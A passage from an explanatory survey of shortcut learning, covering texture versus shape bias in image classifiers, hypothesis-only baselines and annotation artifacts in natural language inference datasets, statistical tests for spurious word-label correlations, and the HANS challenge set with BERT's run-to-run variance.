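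People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For both people and networks, the researchers counted how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Shape bias |
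|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. If a network classified 300 images by shape, 500 by texture and the other 480 as neither, its shape bias would be 37.5%, although it had failed on more than a third of the images. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

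"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" traces the bias to the training pictures. A network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, still has the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers then gave every ImageNet picture the style of a random painting, which makes texture useless as a cue. The patch network's score was only 10.0% on the painted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, against 22% for one trained on the ordinary pictures, so the design can learn to use shape, but ordinary photographs don't require it to. The network trained only on painted pictures was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, classifying 60.2% correctly, against 76.1% for the standard one.

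### Is it texture or local shape?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation. They have three complaints about the cue-conflict images:

- The "texture" also brings along color and pieces of outline. An image with the texture of a chair contains recognizable bits of chairs.
- Style transfer puts the texture everywhere, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of the image. A network that adds up evidence from every position will therefore receive more evidence for the texture.
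- People answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape.

Burgert and colleagues add that a network can prefer one of two conflicting cues without relying on it. For example, it might follow texture when cues conflict but still classify normal photographs well without texture. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that kept most edges, and removed color by converting the images to grayscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

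The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

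The 27.6% is hard to explain if the networks relied on texture alone, because shuffling small pieces of an image leaves the texture intact. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, such as an ear or the rim of a wheel, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence.

Their comparison between cues is less reliable because the edits are not equally strong. By their measurements, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid leaves about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical version of the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture. Accuracy on the smoothed images would probably have fallen further if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. They acknowledge that their edits reduce a cue without fully removing it and can add artifacts, such as the edges of the shuffled blocks. Some modern training methods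 also cut out parts of the training images, which may have prepared networks trained that way for shuffled images.

The disagreement is partly about how to define texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they allow it to contain small shapes, so many bottles side by side count as a bottle texture. Much of what they call texture is classed as local shape in the newer paper. Both accounts are compatible with *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), which concluded that networks can use short edges and the relations between neighboring edges, but not how the parts fit together.

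The cues a network uses also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on other kinds of images and found that networks for medical images depended more on color, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture. Texture is probably the right cue for a field of wheat, since it has no characteristic outline.

A newer cue-conflict test avoids style transfer by putting the wrong surface on three-dimensional computer models of objects. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) produced 120,000 such images from many viewpoints. When only the outer contour conveyed the shape, five leading networks classified by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, a shape bias of about 56%. That is well above the figures for the four networks of 2018, although the images are too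 different for a direct comparison. People asked to name the shape were right 87% of the time. The networks got no such instruction, but the researchers point out that this can't explain the difference, because the networks' shape and texture answers together made up only 61% of trials.

### Outlines without details

When Burgert and colleagues broke up the outline with the 3 by 3 shuffle, people lost only 3.5% of their accuracy, but none of the edits leaves the outline as the only cue. A September 2026 study in *iScience* isolated the outline. According to the dpa-AFX news agency report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks. Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed a patch of fur without a contour, or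 filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which keeps the details and destroys the outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and people consistently did better than the networks when only the silhouette was available. Networks trained on images and text came closer to human accuracy overall, but they lost this advantage when an object's global shape was disrupted or was the only cue. CLIP's near-human results in the table above therefore don't mean that it recognizes objects as people do.

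In a follow-up, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) lists "crossword puzzle", "window screen" and "chain mail" among the networks' answers for cats and butterflies. These answers are understandable, since a field of small crosses looks rather like chain mail and a network that must return one label cannot name both the pattern and the cat. The plain silhouettes are better evidence about outlines because they contain no competing pattern. Geirhos and colleagues' worry about unfamiliar formats applies to the silhouettes too, but testing many networks with different designs and kinds of training makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one training set.

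### Removing a cue inside the network

All these experiments edit the image before the network processes it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, edit the network's internal state instead. A network works through a series of layers, each of which holds numbers for every position in the image. They run the network on an image and on a matched copy without the cue. Then they go back to the first run, pick a layer, and replace the numbers at the cue's position with those from the copy. If z(x) is the score for the class that the network originally predicted, x′ is the copy without the cue, and z_l is the score after a replacement at layer l, they compute

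$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

Suppose that removing the lake lowers the "waterbird" score from 8 to 3. If a replacement at an early layer lowers it to 3.5, W is 0.9, meaning the replacement removes nearly all of the lake's effect. If a replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.5, W is 0.1.

Wang and Lu tested two network designs on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars in which both the background and an accompanying object correlate with the label. In 86% to 93% of the cases, W fell to a low value and stayed there for several consecutive layers, a pattern they call lock-in. The median starting point of lock-in was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

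The subtitle *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed* refers to removing a cue, such as a lake in a photograph of a bird, inside the network rather than from the photograph. Wang and Lu kept only cases where editing the photograph lowered the score. They found that by the later layers, information about the lake has spread to other positions, including those of the bird, so replacing the lake's own positions no longer removes it. Some spreading is to be expected, because layers combine information from different positions. The more useful result is the estimate of when lock-in occurs, after which a local change can't reverse the spreading. The best replacement before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best one after it.

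Their results also show that removing a cue from the image itself can lower accuracy on images where the cue agrees with the label. On Waterbirds, removal raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7% but lowered accuracy on images where the background matched the bird from 98.1% to 93.0%. On UrbanCars, the corresponding changes were from 47.7% to 63.8% and from 98.3% to 90.7%. Editing artifacts may cause some of the loss. The rest would be due to lost information, since the background is sometimes the best evidence available. A drop in accuracy after deleting a background therefore doesn't by itself prove that the network was using the background wrongly.

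## How much of natural language inference can be answered from the hypothesis alone

In natural language inference, removing the premise shows how well a classifier can guess the label from the hypothesis alone, just as background-only pictures show how well an image classifier can guess an object it can't see. Nobody can label "The boy has never been on a bicycle" without its premise, so a classifier that sees only hypotheses should do no better than one that always picks the most common label, which is right about a third of the time on SNLI and MultiNLI. Three studies from 2018 found that hypothesis-only classifiers were right about twice as often on SNLI.

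### How workers wrote the hypotheses

About 2,500 workers contributed to SNLI's 570,152 pairs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw the photo captions but not the photos. After a few workers reused the same sentence for many captions, Bowman and colleagues warned against it. They set no minimum length, and hypothesis lengths clustered around seven words.

Williams and colleagues took the premises for MultiNLI's 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, such as fiction, letters and telephone calls. Only five genres have training data, according to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), so MultiNLI has a "matched" test set with those five genres and a "mismatched" one with the other five.

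Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers fell into routines that let them write three sentences per premise quickly. They give an SNLI example whose premise describes a woman on a loading dock who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men:

- Entailment: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The worker made the premise less specific. Other entailments turn a dog into an "animal" or a guitar into an "instrument".
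- Neutral: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The worker added a plausible purpose. Other neutral hypotheses add details with words like "tall", "sad" or "favorite".
- Contradiction: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The worker negated something. Others wrote about an incompatible activity, and "sleeping" contradicts almost anything people do in photographs. The word "cat" is also common in contradictions, probably because so many captions describe dogs.

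The instructions may have encouraged these routines. Their sample answers for the caption about two running dogs included "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose "to catch a stick", and all three patterns appear in the workers' sentences.

In SNLI, even the length of a hypothesis helps predict its label. Neutral hypotheses have a median length of 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

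### Classifiers trained without the premise

The three studies used different classifiers. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, which looks at single words and pairs of neighboring words but otherwise ignores their order. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, adapted InferSent, a neural network for this task, so that it processed only the hypothesis. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For a hypothesis with words w₁ to w_n, it picks the label

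$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid y)$$

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) later repeated the test on part of SNLI with BERT, a network pretrained on a large amount of other text.

| Classifier given only the hypothesis | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3% | |
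| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| InferSent (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| BERT (Proebsting and Poliak) | 72% | |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that a classifier can use artifacts to label two thirds of SNLI correctly, though some of those answers would be right by luck. If a classifier could determine the label for a share k of the hypotheses and guessed among the three labels for the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/3. By this formula, k is about 51% for SNLI, where accuracy is 67.0%, and about 31% for MultiNLI, where it is 53.9%. Real classifiers have degrees of confidence, so k is only a rough measure of how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels.

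The hypothesis-only baseline can also miss artifacts, including any that involve both sentences. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. A classifier without the premise can't detect this overlap, and researchers have built separate test sets, such as HANS, for it.

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets. On six, it beat the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people had written a hypothesis to fit a given premise and label. Another dataset asks whether someone or something in an event was sentient. The classifier could tell without the premise that experts are sentient and a campaign is not, which is knowledge about the world rather than an artifact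 of wording. In a third case, an automatic procedure had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the classifier seems to have learned that ungrammatical hypotheses were usually not entailed.

Tsuchiya compared SNLI with SICK, a smaller dataset that also derives from photo captions. On SICK, naive Bayes scored 56.7%, the same as always answering "neutral". SICK's makers had generated its sentences with handwritten rules, so Tsuchiya suspects that the bias in SNLI came from having people write the hypotheses. That is plausible, but the classifier also had far less data to learn from on SICK, which has 4,500 training pairs to SNLI's 549,367. Gururangan and colleagues also cite earlier work that found negation and word overlap highly predictive of SICK's labels. A classifier's failure to beat always guessing the most common label is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has no artifacts.

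### Easy and hard test examples

To see how much full models benefit from the leak, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. They called the pairs that fastText had labeled correctly without the premise "easy" and the rest "hard". They then tested three leading models of the time, which had trained on both sentences. Tsuchiya did the same for SNLI with naive Bayes and two LSTM networks, which read a sentence one word at a time.

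| Model given both sentences | Test set | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | SNLI | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| Parallel LSTMs | SNLI | 76.8% | 87.8% | 57.8% |
| Sequential LSTMs | SNLI | 81.4% | 90.1% | 65.6% |
| DAM | MultiNLI, matched | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | MultiNLI, matched | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
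| DIIN | MultiNLI, matched | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues write that the bulk of the models' success is due to the easy examples. This is true, but partly because two thirds of SNLI's test pairs are easy. About 72% of DIIN's correct answers on SNLI came from easy pairs, and 67% would have if DIIN had been equally accurate on easy and hard pairs.

The gap of about 21 points between easy and hard pairs is better evidence. Hard pairs are those where the wording of the hypothesis gave no help or pointed to the wrong label, but some may also be hard for other reasons, such as rare words or a doubtful label, which could explain part of the gap. The scores on hard pairs also show that the models used the premise. DIIN labeled 72.7% of SNLI's hard pairs correctly, while fastText's accuracy on these pairs is zero by construction.

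Tsuchiya also replaced every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. The parallel network still labeled 66.0% of the easy pairs correctly, but only 33.7% of the hard ones. Always choosing the most common label among the easy pairs would get about 37% of them right. He concludes that on easy pairs the networks predict a label from the hypothesis alone, without performing inference. The experiment shows that they can do this without a premise, but not that they ignore the premise when they have one.

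### Testing a word for association with a label

The classifiers show that hypotheses leak information, but not which words are responsible. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label y occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(w,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

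In the 133,629 SNLI training pairs that Proebsting and Poliak analyzed, "sleeping" occurred 1,747 times in the hypotheses, and 84% of those were in contradictions. With the three labels equally common, a hypothesis containing "sleeping" is about two and a half times as likely to be a contradiction as a random one. The word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with contradiction is therefore log₂(0.84 ÷ 0.333), or about 1.33 bits.

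PMI doesn't take account of how much data there is. A word that occurs once has the highest possible PMI with whatever label it happens to have. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count, which pulls rare words toward zero. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, instead proposed a standard significance test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a certain label, they compute

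$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where p₀ is the share expected if the word had no association with the label, here one third. For "sleeping" this gives

$$z = \frac{0.84 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 1747}} \approx 44.9$$

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so at an ordinary threshold many would appear significant by chance. They therefore divided the significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, so z must exceed about 5. The table compares "sleeping" with a rare SNLI word from the same counts and an invented common word.

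| Word | Occurrences | Share with the label | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping" | 1,747 | 84% contradiction | 1.33 | 44.9 |
| "occupied" | 15 | 80% entailment | 1.26 | 3.8 |
| An invented common word | 50,000 | 35% neutral | 0.07 | 7.9 |

By PMI, "occupied" is almost as strongly associated with a label as "sleeping", and the common word has little association. The z-test indicates that the common word's association is not due to chance, though the one for "occupied" could be. Gardner and colleagues found many more words associated with a label in SNLI than PMI would suggest, including "for" and "to" with neutral and "there" and "near" with entailment.

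The test assumes that occurrences of a word are independent, which isn't quite true of SNLI because one worker might have written "The man is sleeping" dozens of times. This hardly matters for "sleeping", but words that only just pass the test may reflect one person's habits. A word can also have a large z but a small effect, as with the invented word, which would improve a guess by less than two percentage points.

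Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show why collecting more data doesn't remove such associations. They take two labels and assume that a word goes equally with both in the language as a whole. The writer thinks of examples at random, but discards those that combine the word with one of the labels with probability r. For every 100 examples kept with the favored label, 100(1 − r) remain with the other, so the favored label's share is

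$$p(y \mid w) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If the writer discards half of the disfavored examples, the share is two thirds no matter how many sentences the writer produces, although a small bias is easier to detect with more sentences.

### Which correlations are spurious?

Gardner and colleagues treat every word that passes the test as an artifact, because they hold that in language understanding all correlations between a single word and a label are spurious. They argue in three steps:

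1. The meaning of a sentence comes from combining its words, and the context can reverse what any word contributes. A film review can contain "amazing" in a negation or as sarcasm.
2. A competent reader therefore doesn't decide from one word alone.
3. A classifier that does so has learned what people tend to write and not how words combine. A dataset meant to test understanding should therefore make every label equally likely given any single word.

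They accept that "amazing" is a useful cue if the aim is only to sort reviews accurately.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, accepts that context can reverse a word's effect on the label, but argues that correlations between words and labels are not all alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive reviews. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. He would remove correlations like the one for "pizza", because the word predicts the label even though changing it would not change the label.

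Eisenstein also objects to the third step, because equal probabilities require an implausible balance. A dataset might contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, each saying that the food was or wasn't great, or was or wasn't disappointing. If reviewers use a negation in one review out of ten, whatever their opinion, then 90% of the reviews containing "great" are positive, even though no annotator has introduced a bias. For neither "great" nor "wasn't" to predict the label, reviewers would have to use a negation in half of all reviews. Even then, replacing "great" with "disappointing" would reverse the opinion, so a word can determine the label without predicting it on its own. He concludes that researchers need knowledge of the subject as well as statistics to decide which correlations are spurious.

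The word "never" is more like "great" than "pizza", because deleting it can change the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such words are more common in language tasks than words like "pizza". Eisenstein notes that his criterion doesn't distinguish negations from adjectives.

Negation does fail another criterion, generalization. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), its correlation with contradiction appears in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) lists failure to generalize as one of three definitions of "spurious" in language research. The other two are a correlation that exists for no genuine reason and, following Gardner and colleagues, any single-word correlation. The correlation between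 "never" and contradiction is spurious by the generalization and single-word definitions, but whether it has a genuine reason is arguable.

Schwartz and Stanovsky mainly object to balancing the data to remove such correlations. They say that balancing single words isn't enough, and give a four-sentence training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorize the pairs and then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would still leave correlations in longer phrases, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. They don't know whether a useful middle point exists.

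They also doubt that balancing is desirable. People usually leave most of the context unstated, so a reader needs default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, even though some gifts disappoint. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would not have these defaults.

These objections are weaker for hypotheses in natural language inference, because almost any hypothesis can have any label, given a suitable premise. "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a premise about a boy in a pool, follows from one about a city where every pool is empty (if the scene is that city), and is neutral toward one about a boy on a bicycle. If a dataset gave each hypothesis three premises, one per label, the hypothesis alone would not predict the label, but a model could still learn from how the sentences relate. Shortcuts that involve both sentences would remain, such as "dog" in the premise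 and "cat" in the hypothesis. VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about pictures, takes a similar approach by pairing each question with a second picture that has a different answer.

Deleting easy examples is a cruder remedy. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign that a pair is not a contradiction.

### Does a full model use the leak?

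An association in the data makes a shortcut possible but doesn't prove that a model takes it. Gardner and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by giving a network trained on SNLI a single word as one sentence and leaving the other empty. The average predicted probability of contradiction was 12.5 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with contradiction than for the 50 least associated. The difference was 14.7 points for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, a one-word input is very unnatural, and the network may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

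In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited whole sentences instead. A language model read unlabeled MultiNLI pairs and proposed surface patterns, each a line of code that returns true or false for a pair. The researchers kept ten patterns that were associated with a label in two separate samples, including word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. A language model then rewrote pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measured how the classifier's probabilities changed.

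BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, but RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining, relied on only six. The strength of an association is a poor predictor of whether a model uses it. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when that combination was present, compared with 2.86 times for "never" and contradiction.

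The edits preserved the label in 94 of 100 rewritten pairs checked. The language model often removed several patterns at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effect of each pattern as an upper limit.

They also tested 13 word patterns in film reviews and found no reliance on any of them. They take this as a sign that sentiment words are part of the task and not shortcuts. But an edit that keeps the sentiment presumably has to replace one positive word with another, which would hardly affect a classifier that only counts positive words.

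### Hypotheses written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models instead of paid workers to write training data. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions written for SNLI's workers and a third of SNLI's training premises, then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the hypotheses the models wrote. A BERT classifier labelled 86% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% of the human-written hypotheses.

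The models wrote much more repetitive hypotheses than the workers did. The word "swimming" occurred 16,281 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, 92% of them in contradictions, so it appears in roughly a third of all GPT-4's contradictions. A naive Bayes classifier that used only ten words scored above 60% on each of the three machine-written datasets but barely beat the majority-class rate on SNLI.

Some of the patterns in GPT-4's hypotheses were the same as those in the SNLI workers'. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI's. Wrong labels don't explain why the hypotheses reveal their labels, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample and 92.7% of SNLI's.

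The tests used raw output from 2023 models, while most developers filter machine-written data before using it. Filtering only for correct labels would not help much, because a contradiction about swimming in a pool can be correctly labeled and still be guessable from the hypothesis alone.

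## HANS and other test sets built to break language shortcuts

Researchers test for shortcuts that involve both sentences, such as how many words they share, by writing sentence pairs on which a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer. They call such a collection a challenge set. The best-known one for natural language inference is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues published in 2019.

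### Three rules about shared words

HANS tests for three rules that a model might use to decide that a premise entails a hypothesis.

| Rule | Answers "entailment" whenever | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
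| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, because a clause is an unbroken run of words, and any such run from the premise contains only the premise's words. A model that follows the lexical overlap rule fails on all three examples, while a model that follows only the constituent rule fails on just the last. McCoy and colleagues kept the three kinds of example separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is also an unbroken run of words from its premise.

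HANS has 30 templates, ten for each rule, and 1,000 sentence pairs generated from each template. Each rule gives the right answer in five of its templates and the wrong answer in the other five. One template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

Templates allow two controls that would be difficult with sentences from real text. First, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in every combination, such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "actor" with "call", "see" and "advise". Otherwise, given "The student read the book", a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books can't read. Second, HANS controls for verbs that take different kinds of object. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail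 "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model would have little chance to learn this if its training data only used "believed" with a noun as its object. HANS therefore uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each construction the template needs.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear. For the premise "The judge helped the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge", "neutral" is plausible because each could have helped the other, but "contradiction" is also plausible because the premise suggests that only the judge helped. McCoy and colleagues took each model's most probable label and counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as non-entailment. Adding the two probabilities instead, or training the models on two labels from the start, made little difference.

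### Why the rules work on MultiNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training pairs to which each rule applies. Each rule's count includes the counts in the rows below it.

| Rule | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The training set has 392,702 pairs, so the 261 that contradict the lexical overlap rule make up less than 0.1% of it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" in such cases and keep the overlap rule for the rest. Only the other 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 in the training set, would still contradict the rule. One example is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory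 of consistency".

Pairs that support the rule are also rare, at about 0.5% of the training set. Models probably learn it anyway because looser versions of the rule apply far more often. Ravuru and Srivastava found that 54% of MultiNLI pairs sharing more than half the words of the shorter sentence were entailments, compared with a third of all pairs. These high-overlap pairs included 39% of all entailments. A model can improve its predictions on much of the data by becoming more confident of entailment as the overlap grows, and in HANS the overlap is always complete.

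### How models and people did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. DAM ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and BERT is the only one that was pretrained. The table gives their accuracy on MultiNLI and on the HANS pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
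|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Every model scored at least 93% on the pairs where the rule is right. Guessing would give 50% on both kinds of pair, but the models answered "entailment" almost every time.

An overall HANS score hides the difference between a model's accuracy on entailment and non-entailment pairs. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. BERT averages about 55% over all six parts of HANS, which could be mistaken for near-random guessing. Accuracy on non-entailment pairs is therefore the figure to compare.

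BERT's accuracy was below 10% in 9 of the 15 templates where the rule fails. It scored 0% on swaps of subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It correctly labeled pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran" as non-entailment about half the time, but scored 0% on pairs like "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" and "The doctors resigned".

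HANS has no low-overlap pairs, so it alone can't show that overlap caused these answers. A model might answer "entailment" to any short, odd sentence about doctors and lawyers. Ravuru and Srivastava provide better evidence by editing MultiNLI pairs. When they reduced the overlap without changing the correct label, the probability BERT assigned to entailment fell by 11 to 15 percentage points on average.

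McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. Earlier tests had found that BERT is good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think BERT had the necessary grammar, but that MultiNLI didn't show how grammar affects inference. Model design also matters, since SPINN did better than DAM and ESIM on two of the three rules when trained on the same data.

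Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The 76% comes from the 95 workers who answered every control question correctly, after McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105. Some of the sentences are known to confuse readers. The workers were about equally accurate on entailment pairs (75%) and non-entailment pairs (77%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from treating word overlap as a sign of entailment.

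### Training on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates to the MultiNLI training set, enlarging it by about 8%. Trained on this larger set, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS and ESIM scored at least 99%, while BERT's MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.4%, up from 84.1%). DAM reached only 26% on the lexical overlap pairs where the rule fails, because it ignores word order and many of those pairs can't be solved without it.

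A perfect score might only mean that a model had memorized the templates. To check, they left six templates at a time out of the added data and tested the models on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Template left out | Correct label | MultiNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
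| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | Entailment | 100% | 3% |

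BERT generalized to some new constructions, but it also learned new shortcuts. When the added passive sentences were all non-entailments, it seems to have learned that a passive premise means non-entailment, and it then failed on passives it had previously classified correctly.

The researchers also tested BERT on another team's dataset of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. On non-entailment pairs, the added training examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. HANS sentences are mostly short, which may explain the difference.

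### A hundred runs of the same training

The BERT scores above come from a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the training 100 times. Each run started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same MultiNLI data, so the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final classification layer.

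| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Lexical overlap, rule wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Subsequence, rule wrong | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent, rule wrong | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The runs had almost identical MultiNLI scores, so those scores could not be used to predict their HANS results. Accuracy on subject-object swaps varied widely between runs, and the 0% in the original study was at the bottom of the range. The runs failed much more consistently on passives, and even the best run scored barely above chance on the lexical overlap pairs as a whole.

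The spread also affects comparisons between training methods. The standard deviation on the lexical overlap pairs was σ = 12 points. If someone trains two methods k times each and compares the averages, chance alone produces a difference with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

assuming that both methods vary as much as BERT did. With one run each, this is about 17 points, so a 15-point improvement could easily be luck. With ten runs each, it is about 5 points.

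McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different parameter settings fit MultiNLI equally well, and that small chance differences decide which one a training run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the runs that did well on the lexical overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

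### Stress tests

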